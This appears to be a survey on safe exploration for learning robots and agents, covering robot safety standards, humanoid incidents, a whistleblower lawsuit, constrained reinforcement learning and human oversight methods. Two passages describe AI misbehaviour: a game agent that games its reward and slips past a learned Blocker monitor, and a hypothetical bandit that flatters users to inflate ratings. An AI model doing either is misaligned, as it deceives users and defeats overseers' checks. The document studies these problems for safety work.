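Separation monitoring lets an agent practise fast as long as its trainer stays back. The required distance depends on how long the robot takes to stop. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second and the sensors take a tenth of a second to detect them. The arm from the table is moving towards the person at 1 metre per second and takes another half second to brake. The person covers 96 centimetres and the arm 35, so the robot must start to react when they are about 1.3 metres apart. If the arm moves at 0.25 metres per second, the distance is about 40 centimetres. Separation monitoring works well for a trainer who scores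 the robot's behaviour from across the room, but not for one who hands it objects or corrects its grip.

Working closer to a robot requires limits on its force. The standard distinguishes contact that pushes a body part away from contact that clamps it. It also sets separate limits for pressure, which matters most with sharp edges, and for total force, which matters most with broad or padded surfaces.

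In a collision, force rises with speed. If a robot with moving mass m hits a body part that can't move away and behaves like a spring of stiffness k, all of the robot's kinetic energy goes into compressing the spring:

½mv² = F²/(2k), so F = v√(mk)

As an illustration, a collision with a mass of 10 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre produces a peak force of 125 newtons at 0.25 metres per second and 500 newtons at 1 metre per second. If the limit for the body part struck were 250 newtons, the robot could not exceed 0.5 metres per second. The force is lower if the body part can move away.

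A low speed helps much less when the robot clamps someone, because the motors can keep pushing after the arm has stopped, as happened in 1984. Sanderson and colleagues proposed software that reverses the robot when it meets an unexpected obstruction, and one US manufacturer had already developed such a system.

A robot cannot learn some skills, such as catching a falling object, without exceeding the permitted speed. A limiter that overrides the robot's learned policy can still protect the trainer, and engineers can build the same kind of constraint into the learning algorithm, but either one also prevents the robot from practising such skills.

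Learning also makes safety testing harder. According to Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025), engineers can validate only a robot's use for a particular job as collaborative, not the robot itself. A robot arm that is harmless with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a blade, so approving the arm alone would prove little. But a learning agent keeps changing how it does the job. If it updates its policy after engineers measure the contact forces, the measurements may no longer apply. They remain useful only if something outside the policy guarantees that the maximum speed and force stay the same.

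The revised standard offers one way around this by creating a class of robots designed to be so weak that they pose no significant danger, and relaxing the requirements for their control systems. An agent controlling such a robot could explore more freely, because even its worst movement would do little harm. The robot could not lift much, though, and OSHA warns that even robots with a payload of 3 kilograms can do very dangerous jobs.

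### Homes, public places and robots that walk

None of these limits was written for a home. ISO excludes consumer products from Part 1, along with medical and healthcare robots and service robots that the public can approach. The ISO 10218 series assumes a workplace that is closed to the public and admits only working adults. A household robot that is still learning its tasks therefore falls outside the standard, even though it may work near small children. General product-safety law still applies, but it does not include the 250-millimetre limit.

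The new edition of ISO 10218 partly covers walking robots. The old edition excluded robots on mobile platforms altogether, while the new one excludes only the dangers that come from their mobility, according to a comment by a reader named Akshay Chalana on The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The published scope supports this reading. The standard can therefore cover what a factory humanoid does with its arms, but not the robot walking into someone or falling on them. In 2025, ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance.

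The usual remedy of stopping the machine works less well for a robot that has to balance. A fixed arm can lock its brakes and stay where it is, but a standing humanoid that loses power falls over. Stopping one that is leaning over its trainer may therefore be worse than letting it take another step. Unitree's H1 is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 47 kilograms, according to *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* in New Atlas. If its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres in a fall, it releases about 370 joules, more than 70 times the energy of the fast arm in the table.

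### Humanoids that thrashed or kicked

Engineers often hang a humanoid from a frame or crane so that it can't fall during a test. In two incidents in 2025, hanging the robot may have made it more dangerous.

The first incident became known through a video that spread in May. It shows what appears to be an H1 flailing its arms and legs close to two people working on it. An H1's joints can produce 360 newton-metres of torque, enough to push with 600 newtons, roughly the weight of a 60-kilogram person, at 60 centimetres from the joint. New Atlas reports that a tether held the robot by its head, and cites a YouTube channel's suggestion that this upset its sense of balance, so that it reacted as if it were falling. The people beside it may instead have started a program that did not run as they expected. Unitree had confirmed neither explanation when the article appeared, and accounts differ on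 whether the robot was at a public event or in a factory. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the robot was exploring, but the cause is too uncertain to rule that out.

More is known about the second. In July, an H1 belonging to the robot-fighting company REK thrashed while hanging from a crane until the whole apparatus crashed down, narrowly missing the technicians. *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) quotes Cix Liv of REK, who explained afterwards that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground." Nobody had independently verified the video, and some people suspected a publicity stunt. Liv had asked viewers to make the video go viral so that he could pay for repairs.

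Liv's explanation is plausible. A policy for standing and walking learns how pushing against the floor moves the body. When the feet hang in the air, the same leg movements no longer correct the robot's posture, so the policy may call for larger and larger ones. If that happened, the harm came from a trained policy in a situation it had not learned to handle. Exploration would not be the cause, because the robot would have done the same with its learning switched off. Practice in a harness might even have prevented the harm.

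In December, another Unitree humanoid, the smaller G1, reportedly kicked an engineer in the groin during a test in China. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* collects press coverage of the incident, with machine-written summaries. The summaries agree that the robot was copying a person's movements, and one headline calls the man it kicked its teleoperator. Most describe pain or an injury, but one finds no report of harm. One attributes the kick to a delay in the robot's response and another to an error in measuring distance, so the coverage is weak evidence for the cause. But this robot does not seem to have been exploring either, since it was copying a kick by its operator, who seems to have been standing where the robot's kick landed.

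These cases do not show that exploration is harmless. They became known because someone filmed a spectacular failure and the video spread. A robot that bruises a graduate student during a training run or pinches a technician's finger is much less likely to make the news. The lack of known injuries may also partly reflect the use of simulators, and it is weak evidence of what would happen if more robots explored beside people.

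### The lawsuit against Figure AI

The most serious allegations concern Figure AI, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots for factories and homes. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He claims Figure fired him for raising safety concerns.

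Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports Gruendel's claim that when he joined Figure, it had no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the risks of its robots. He says that in impact tests in July 2025, a robot struck with 20 times the force that causes pain, which he calculated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing the employee beside it and leaving a gash 6 millimetres deep in the steel door.

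Other allegations concern protections that factories have relied on for decades. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post about the complaint, describes employees standing close to the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops, and a robot that came within about 60 centimetres of kicking someone in the head. Gruendel says that Figure dropped plans to certify its emergency stop and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. If this is accurate, the employees had neither a fence, which makes it acceptable to run a robot fast, nor the slow speed and handheld switch that are used in place of one.

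Figure rejects these claims. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that a spokesperson said Gruendel was dismissed for "poor performance" and that the company would refute the allegations in court. Gruendel says Figure told him the reason was a change in business direction, and that it had given him a raise and a positive review weeks before dismissing him. In early December 2026, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) reported that none of the claims had yet been tested at trial.

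So far, neither the refrigerator incident nor the near-kick is evidence of exploration. Gruendel calls the first a malfunction, and the published accounts do not mention learning in either case. A policy could behave this way because it was badly trained, a sensor failed, or somebody was testing a new version. To tell these causes apart, investigators would need a record of which policy was running and whether the robot was still learning.

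Such records matter more as the number of robots grows. Modern Robotics & A.I. cites a November 2026 interview in which Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said the company had "well over a thousand" robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff. Figure is also trying its robots in homes, and said in September that they had completed 237 of 420 household tasks in 30 homes where they had not trained. The failures may have been harmless, since a robot that simply stops also fails the task, but nobody outside the company has tested its home demonstrations.

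Sanderson and colleagues cite a Swedish rate of one accident for every 40 robots in 1977. At that rate, a thousand robots would cause 25 accidents a year. Figure's machines have little in common with Swedish factory robots of the 1970s, so their rate could be far lower or far higher. Gruendel says incident reports were missing when he arrived at Figure, and without them the company would have no good way to determine its accident rate.

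## Algorithms that limit what an agent may try

A speed limit or an emergency stop works from outside the agent, whatever the agent has learned. Designers can also build a limit into the learning itself, so that the agent tries fewer harmful actions in the first place. Most research on this uses the constrained Markov decision process. It combines the usual states, actions and rewards with the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and adds a cost, which is a number that measures some harm, and a limit on that cost. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the problem as

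maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the expected total reward under the policy π, J_C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the limit. Later rewards and costs usually count for a little less.

Suppose a household robot is learning to hand cups to people. An episode is one attempt, from picking up the cup to letting go of it. The cost is 1 for each unwanted contact with the person, and the limit is 0.1, or one contact in every ten episodes on average. The designers have to write this cost function in advance, and the robot needs sensors that register the contacts. They also have to decide how to weight severity, because at a cost of 1 per contact, a blow to the face counts the same as a brushed sleeve.

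With a limit, designers state how much harm they will accept and leave the algorithm to find the penalty. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each contact from the reward would be simpler, but the right penalty is hard to guess. When Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with fixed penalties, it still behaved very unsafely at a penalty of 1. A penalty of 5 kept unsafe behavior down, but the robot never learned to earn any reward.

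### A price on harm

The Lagrangian method is a widely used way to find it. The algorithm puts a price λ on the cost and trains the policy to maximise

J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

After each round of training, it adjusts the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, and η sets how fast.

The penalty for contact takes time to change the robot's behavior. Suppose η is 0.1, the penalty starts at zero, and the cup robot causes 0.6 contacts per episode because it reaches straight across people, which earns it 1 extra unit of reward per contact. The penalty then rises by 0.05 per round, so reaching across people stays worthwhile for 20 rounds. Once the robot stops, the penalty falls by at most 0.01 per round, so the robot may be overcautious for a long time before reaching across people becomes worthwhile again. *CSPO* (Belouadah,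 Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) identifies this lag as the reason costs swing above and below the limit under Lagrangian methods.

The method guarantees that the policy satisfies the limit only once training has settled down. In an experiment by Achiam and colleagues, a four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, around the 350th round, and then exceeded it sharply because the penalty could not rise fast enough. In simpler tasks, they found that starting with a very high penalty of 1,000 kept the agent within the limit but could substantially reduce its reward.

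We can therefore infer little from a limit on the final policy about what trainers experience during training. Suppose the cup robot trains for 1,000 episodes. It causes 0.6 contacts per episode in the first 200 and 0.1, exactly the limit, in the other 800. That makes 120 + 80 = 200 contacts, twice the 100 we would get by multiplying the limit by the number of episodes. Trainers in the first 200 episodes receive 60% of the contacts.

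Belouadah and colleagues add a second, immediate penalty to the existing one whenever the cost is above the limit. The added penalty grows with the excess, but it is smaller where a slight change in the policy changes the cost a lot, since a strong correction there would overshoot. It disappears once the policy is within the limit, so it doesn't change which final policy is best. It shortens the periods of excess cost, but it applies only after the agent has exceeded the limit.

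### Small steps from a policy that is already safe

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation to keep every policy during training close to the cost limit. At each update, the algorithm considers only policies that differ slightly from the current one. It picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. It recalculates the penalty weight on cost from scratch each time, so the weight does not lag behind changes in the policy. If an update goes wrong and no nearby policy satisfies the limit, the next update ignores the reward and only reduces the cost.

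The predictions come from data gathered under the current policy, so they can be slightly wrong for the new one. Achiam and colleagues prove that the error has a ceiling:

J_C(new π) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

In this formula, δ is the largest permitted difference between the two policies, and γ is the factor by which rewards and costs shrink with each step of delay. ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose a single action. In their tests, Belouadah and colleagues set δ to 0.01 and γ to 0.99, which makes the permitted excess 1,400ε. If ε is only 0.01, the cost can exceed the limit by 14. That excess is large for a limit of 25, and it makes the guarantee useless for a limit of 0.1 contacts.

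In practice the algorithm did much better than this worst case. In the simplest of Achiam and colleagues' simulated tasks, costs followed the limit almost exactly. In Belouadah and colleagues' results, however, the algorithm exceeded a limit of 25 in three of four navigation tasks, ending with costs of 26.9, 27.4 and 33.3.

The approach also needs a starting policy that already satisfies the limit. A robot that has learned nothing doesn't have one, so somebody has to supply it, for example by programming cautious movements by hand. Because the limit applies to expected cost, a robot whose policy satisfies it can still hurt someone in a particular episode.

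### Replacing an unsafe action

A shield, or safety layer, checks each action before the agent carries it out. Gu and colleagues distinguish three designs. Action masking removes unsafe actions from the agent's options before it chooses. Action replacement swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one, and action projection changes it to a safe action close to the original. If the cup robot chooses to move its hand at 1 metre per second when the safe limit at its distance from a person is 0.4, replacement might stop the hand, while projection would slow it to 0.4. A human supervisor who blocks actions does the same job but has to spend their own time on it.

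Unlike a penalty, a shield can prevent harm from the first episode. But it has to identify unsafe actions before the agent takes them, so it needs a model of what each action will do, and its guarantee depends on how accurate that model is. Gu and colleagues mention a method that has formal proofs of safety but still permits unsafe actions when its model is wrong.

Recent methods try to allow for errors in the model. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on old data. Before each action, the algorithm adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then handing control to the cautious policy. The estimate is higher where the consequences are less certain. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over at once.

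For instance, suppose the limit is 25 and the agent has incurred a cost of 12. If the new action followed by the cautious policy could cost another 10, the agent may go ahead, because the total would be 22. If it could cost another 14, the total would be 26, so the cautious policy takes over. As the agent gathers data, the estimates become less pessimistic and the agent can try more.

The agent plans its exploration inside a learned model of the world, where an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have to take over. The agent then receives only the reward that the cautious policy would be expected to earn, so it learns to avoid takeovers when it can safely do better. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that designers know how far the simulator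 can differ from reality.

### Moving outwards from known-safe actions

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues proposed in 2015, starts from a few actions already known to be safe and gradually extends the set. It assumes that similar actions have similar effects. Gu and colleagues report that its developers tested it on film recommendations and therapeutic electrical stimulation of the spinal cord.

Suppose a therapist measures a patient's safety margin during stimulation. The margin must stay above zero, and the therapist knows that it changes by at most 0.3 for each unit of stimulation strength. At strength 2 the margin is at least 0.6, so every strength up to 4 must be safe. The algorithm then tries 3.5 and finds a margin of at least 0.45, so it can extend the safe range to 5 without trying a strength that might be unsafe. Because measurements are noisy, the algorithm uses the lowest margin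 that is plausible given the data, and its safety guarantee holds with high probability.

The method depends on the figure of 0.3, so if the margin can fall faster than that in some patients, the algorithm may classify a painful strength as safe. It also can't skip over painful strengths. If strengths from 5 to 6 hurt but 8 would work best, the algorithm will never reach 8. Wendl and colleagues point out that this family of methods usually handles only a few adjustable settings and ignores how one action affects the next, so it suits a stimulator better than a walking robot.

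*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to whole policies. The algorithm draws many random models of how the world might work and accepts a policy only if its expected cost is within a slightly tightened limit in every one of them. If one of the models is close enough to reality, the policy is actually safe. When each model has a 1% chance of being close enough, 299 models give a 95% chance that at least one is, but when the chance is 0.01%, it takes about 30,000. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer models than their theory requires were enough in practice.

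They tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. The cost was the energy the car lost in collisions. Starting from recorded drives, the car improved while staying within its cost limit throughout, whereas a version that used only the average of its cost estimates had higher costs. The test used real hardware, but the averages come from only three runs, and the obstacle was a stack of tyres. Someone also has to put the car back at the start after each episode, which adds to the trainers' burden.

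Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that some prior knowledge is necessary. Without any assumptions about how the world works, they write, "no policy can be certified as safe". The methods differ in who supplies this knowledge and in what form.

### Earning each trial in advance

Conservative bandits need no model of danger, only a trusted default option, called the baseline. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, introduce them with an invented company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The total reward must therefore satisfy

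μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t at every step t

where μ(s) is the average reward of the option chosen at step s, μ₀ is the baseline's average reward, and α is the allowance, here 0.1. The left side minus the right side is the budget. Using the baseline adds αμ₀ to it, and a bad trial reduces it.

With a baseline reward of 0.8 per step and an allowance of 5%, the total reward must average at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 per step. Each baseline step earns 0.8, which adds 0.04 to the budget. An untested option might earn nothing, so trying it could use up 0.76. Since 0.76/0.04 = 19, the algorithm needs 19 baseline steps before each such trial. After 20 steps, the total is at least 15.2, which is 95% of the 16 that the baseline would have earned.

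Trials require less savings as evidence comes in. Once the algorithm has enough evidence that the new option earns at least 0.5, another trial uses up at most 0.26, which seven baseline steps can cover. At 0.76 or more, a trial needs no savings. Wu and colleagues compare this with a cruder plan that uses only the baseline until the savings would cover all the losses that learning could cause. The crude plan multiplies the worst-case regret by roughly 1/(αμ₀), or 25 in this example, while the gradual plan only adds a fixed amount to it.

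The constraint must hold at every step, which ordinary bandit algorithms do not ensure. In the experiments in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), the budget of a standard upper-confidence-bound algorithm was sometimes negative, while algorithms required to respect the constraint never broke it. The guarantee requires a good estimate of the baseline's reward. Wu and colleagues first assume that the company knows this reward from long use of the baseline, then show that learning it along the way adds little difficulty.

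The idea is harder to apply to a robot. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that when actions have later consequences, a step under the baseline policy may not add to the budget immediately. For example, a trial that leaves a cup on the edge of a table can also spoil the next few baseline steps.

This constraint was designed to protect a company's revenue, and it protects the total across all users rather than each user. In the example, 19 people get the usual 0.8 and the twentieth gets nothing, which satisfies the constraint exactly. If the options are treatments, one patient in 20 may receive a useless one, although the clinic's average never falls by more than 5%. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) nevertheless recommends the approach for health care, on the grounds that losses larger than the baseline's are unacceptable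 in some tasks.

The person who chooses the allowance is usually not the person the algorithm experiments on. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), which extends the method to options with shared features, describes a large allowance as a sign that "the manager is willing to take risk". To protect individuals, designers would need a separate budget for each person. That works for someone who uses an app every day, but a person who visits once has no earlier baseline steps to draw on, so the algorithm could never try anything uncertain on them.

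### Violations at the end and along the way

Researchers compare these algorithms on standard sets of simulated tasks. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safe-learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Simulated bodies had to walk, push a block or reach for a target without entering forbidden areas, moving too fast or breaking similar rules. A policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. The table shows five of the methods and an ordinary algorithm that ignores costs. A win means the highest reward among the safe policies on a task.

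| Method | How it handles cost | Safe on easiest level | Safe on hardest level | Wins out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 25% | 0% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 88% | 25% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Lagrangian price | 88% | 100% | 2 |
| PPOPID | Price that also reacts to sudden changes | 100% | 88% | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows while cost is too high | 62% | 75% | 8 |
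| FOCOPS | Small updates within a cost limit | 75% | 88% | 6 |

The plain Lagrangian method was the safest overall but rarely earned the most reward. P3O earned the most reward most often but was unsafe on more than a quarter of the tasks. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the limit from 25 to 15 for the Lagrangian method, its reward fell by much more than it rose when they raised the limit to 35.

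These figures describe only the finished policies. For four of the methods on the easiest level, Tomilin and colleagues also measured the average excess during training, as a fraction of the limit. The cup robot with 200 contacts would score 1, because it exceeds its limit by 0.5 for a fifth of the time, which gives an average excess of 0.1, equal to the limit. P3O scored more than 1 on a task that required a humanoid to run below a speed limit. Of the eight tasks, it had the largest excess on seven and learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five, so some of its speed may have come from taking more risks.

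In the running task, three of the four methods exceeded the limit during training, although all four satisfied it at the end. Someone choosing a method from the final results would miss this. In two navigation tasks, all four clearly exceeded the limit while learning. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the agent having to discover what is unsafe before it can avoid it.

Belouadah and colleagues counted violations in a different set of nine tasks. In one, where a simple robot moves to a series of goals, their method violated the limit 66 times on average, compared with 112 for the Lagrangian method. It took 3.1 rounds of 20,000 training steps, or about 62,000 steps, to get back within the limit, compared with 7.1 rounds for the Lagrangian method. In another navigation task, their method recovered faster but committed more violations, 104 against 83. Their official measure of how often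 violations happen excludes the first 30% of training, when the agent knows least and people around it probably need the most protection.

Averages over several runs also hide how much the runs differ. On the task with the series of goals, one competing method averaged 98 violations, with a standard deviation of 109. Researchers can repeat a simulated run ten times, but people who train a real robot usually go through only one run, which may be one of the bad ones.

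### Practising in a simulator first

Tomilin and colleagues trained for 500 million steps in each run. For their humanoid, which takes a step every 0.015 seconds, that is about 87 days of uninterrupted movement. Their simulator can run those steps in roughly 25 minutes at top speed. No one could stand beside a robot for 87 days, so practising in simulation is often the only realistic way for it to learn a difficult skill.

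Training in simulation first helps most if the simulator is accurate. If the cup robot goes through its 200 worst episodes in simulation and then works with people at 0.1 contacts per episode, the remaining 800 episodes cause 80 contacts instead of 200. But if the simulated people pull their hands back faster than real ones do, the robot may cause 0.2 contacts per episode, or 160 in total, and most of the benefit is lost.

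Methods such as Wendl and colleagues' need an upper limit on how much a robot's joints differ from the simulated ones. Designers can measure that difference, but it is hard to see how anyone could establish a similar limit for the difference between a real toddler and a simulated one. Gu and colleagues report that agents trained with copies of themselves do not cooperate very well with people. They also cite evidence that people change their feedback depending on the robot's current behavior, so a simulated trainer that always gives the same feedback for the same action would be misleading.

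Designers also need data about people. Gu and colleagues discuss mixed reality as one way to collect it, with real people wearing headsets and interacting with virtual robots. This removes the danger of being hit, but the headsets are inconvenient and can cause fatigue and motion sickness.

Unsafe behavior learned in simulation can also be hard to correct. Tomilin and colleagues first trained agents without any limit, then continued with safe-learning methods. All but one of the methods still exceeded the limit in a task with a robot arm, though the same procedure helped on a walking task. It therefore seems wise to apply the limit in the simulator too. Agents also have difficulty learning from camera images, which a household robot will probably need to see where people are. When agents had to learn from images instead of exact measurements, no method learned anything useful on five of the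 eight tasks.

### Annoyance and influence

None of the costs in these benchmarks involves a person's state of mind. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a widely used benchmark, and lists their violations as touching hazards, moving them, leaving safe regions and going too fast. A simulator can detect all of these exactly. Some burdens on people, such as the questions an agent asks or the minutes spent answering them, are almost as easy to count, and designers can limit these or subtract them from the reward. But no sensor measures how annoyed a person is, or whether an agent has changed what the person wants.

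A Lagrangian method or constrained policy optimisation would have to use a substitute for the burden on users, such as complaints. Suppose an app has a limit of 0.1 complaints per session, and one annoyed user in ten complains. The app could annoy someone in every session without exceeding the limit. It could also reduce complaints by directing its experiments at people who rarely complain, which would shift the burden onto them without reducing it.

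A shield has to check actions one at a time, and no single reminder is unsafe. The fifth reminder in an hour may be infuriating, but how many are too many depends on the person and on what else has happened that day. The method that adds up costs during an episode could handle repetition if someone specified the cost of each reminder. To limit the agent's influence on people, it would also need a cautious policy known not to manipulate anyone, which designers could not check directly.

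SafeOpt's assumption that similar actions have similar effects may be reasonable for the number of reminders per day, but it is much less reasonable for their wording, since changing one word can turn a joke into an insult. An agent's influence on people also takes time to show. If a health app gradually makes its users anxious, their responses may look fine for weeks, and the algorithm will keep extending its safe set based on those responses.

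Manipulating users can let a conservative bandit explore more. In the earlier example, each baseline step adds 0.04 to the budget. If flattering messages raise users' ratings from 0.8 to 0.9 without serving them any better, each step adds 0.14, and the algorithm needs only six steps instead of 19 before it can run a trial that might earn nothing.

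## Human supervisors who step in during training

A shield can block a harmful action only if somebody has already specified what counts as harmful. When nobody can specify that in advance, a person can watch the agent and stop it before it does damage. This makes exploration safer but requires hours of human labour.

### Blocking actions by hand

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) turned this kind of supervision into a training method called human intervention reinforcement learning. A human overseer sees each action the agent proposes before it takes effect. If the action is catastrophic, meaning the overseer would never accept it, the overseer substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. The overseer lets merely poor actions go ahead, so a car that is learning may drive too slowly but may not hit a pedestrian.

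The overseer's decisions become training data for a classifier, the Blocker, which learns to predict what the person would block and takes over for the rest of training. Saunders and colleagues set it to favor blocking a harmless action over allowing a catastrophe.

The researchers tested the method on three Atari games. Two of them acted as overseers for the first 4.5 hours of training, with the game slowed down for them, and the Blocker then worked for 12 to 24 hours at full speed. Losing at Atari harms nobody, so they picked one event in each game to count as a catastrophe. An overseer could prevent all of these events at the last moment without being good at the game.

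| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 1 per 10,000 frames, down from 50 |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents that received a large penalty but were not blocked caused far fewer, though they never stopped completely. In Pong, the reason seems to have been forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. It stopped trying the action only when the researchers switched off both its learning and its random choices, so an agent like this needs blocking for as long as it keeps learning.

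Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the easy first level than by playing the second level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer to kill it. The Blocker had apparently not learned to recognise danger there, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training examples and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. The quick repair is encouraging, but they found the problem only after the agent had died many times.

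They also estimated how much human time the method needs:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

Oversight takes more human time as the agent becomes safer. Once the Pong agent had mostly learned to avoid the catastrophe, ρ was around 100,000. If it had been that high from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous oversight, and the overseer would have blocked an action about once every 22 hours instead of about once every two minutes. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year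 of oversight.

Having the agent seek out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them, can save time because the Blocker gets its examples sooner. However, this depends on the person never missing a catastrophe. The method also requires a task slow enough for a person to react, which rules out many fast robot movements.

### Who decides when control changes hands

Much of the early research on takeovers used imitation learning, in which the robot copies its supervisor instead of trying to increase a reward. Such a robot doesn't explore on purpose, but it still makes mistakes while it learns, so its supervisor has the same work to do.

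In DAgger, an influential training method, the robot acts while an expert supplies the actions they would have taken. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that this can be unsafe because the expert isn't fully in control. The expert's instructions may also be poor, since a driver who turns the wheel and feels no immediate response tends to misjudge the next turn. In HG-DAgger, the expert decides when to take over and has full control until they hand it back. The robot learns from what the expert does during that time. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues tested the method on simulated and real driving.

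This requires the person to watch all the time. Alternatively, the robot can request a takeover. A method called SafeDAgger predicts how far the robot's action would differ from the supervisor's and calls the supervisor when the predicted difference is too large. With the usual setting, it classifies about a fifth of situations as unsafe, so control can switch constantly between the robot and the supervisor.

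At each switch, the supervisor has to drop other work and get their bearings. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) reduced the number of switches by making it harder to return control to the robot than to request help. In a later test, the supervisor took over when the predicted difference exceeded 0.015, and the robot regained control only when the actual difference was below a quarter of that. LazyDAgger needed about 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger, both in simulation and when a real robot handled fabric.

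A large difference between two actions is not always dangerous, however. A robot can safely move its hand through empty space in many ways, but it has little room for error when it brings a fork to someone's mouth. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses two other signals, novelty and risk. It measures novelty by how much five separately trained copies of the policy disagree, and risk as one minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task. The supervisor sets a budget, such as 1%, and the robot calls for help when a situation is among the 1% most novel or the 1% most risky it has encountered.

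The budget reflects how much help is available, which may be less than the robot needs. If 5% of situations are dangerous, a robot with a budget of 1% will handle many of them alone.

Hoque and colleagues define a supervisor's burden as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of takeovers per episode, L is the time lost in switching, and I is the average length of a takeover, with time counted in robot actions. When they trained a simulated arm to place a ring over a peg, SafeDAgger called for 3.89 takeovers per successful episode, with 19.8 human actions in total. ThriftyDAgger called for only 0.88 but needed 43.6 human actions. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger is the lighter burden only if each switch costs as much time as about eight actions. It also produced the better robot, which then succeeded on its own in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 24 for SafeDAgger.

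In the same experiment, all 83 training episodes succeeded when the supervisor kept watch and decided when to step in. When the robot decided instead, so that nobody had to keep watch, 10 of 86 episodes failed under ThriftyDAgger, 25 of 73 under SafeDAgger and 30 of 67 under LazyDAgger. A failure meant only that the ring was not on the peg in time, but a robot that doesn't recognise that it is about to fail may also not recognise that it is about to hurt someone.

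### What supervision feels like

To measure the burden on people, Hoque and colleagues had 10 participants, aged 18 to 37, supervise three simulated robots at once. Each participant tried all four methods in random order. If a method let the robots decide when to ask for help, participants played a memory card game until a chime called them. If it left that decision to the participants, they watched all three robots throughout and had no card game.

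| Method | Who decides | Takeovers | Time spent steering | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 10.6 | 533 s | 5.1 | No card game |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 22.1 | 448 s | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 10.0 | 415 s | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 7.9 | 365 s | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Afterwards, participants rated mental demand and frustration from 1 to 5. Both ratings were similar for ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger, and significantly higher for HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. Participants found it cumbersome to keep track of three robots under HG-DAgger. SafeDAgger frustrated them because they could make little progress in the card game and felt that the robots kept needing help in nearly identical situations.

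The table understates the burden of HG-DAgger, because participants had to pay attention for the whole 793-second session, even when they weren't steering. On the other hand, the robots that asked for help waited in a queue until the participant was free, whereas a real robot losing its grip on a pan of hot oil would need help immediately.

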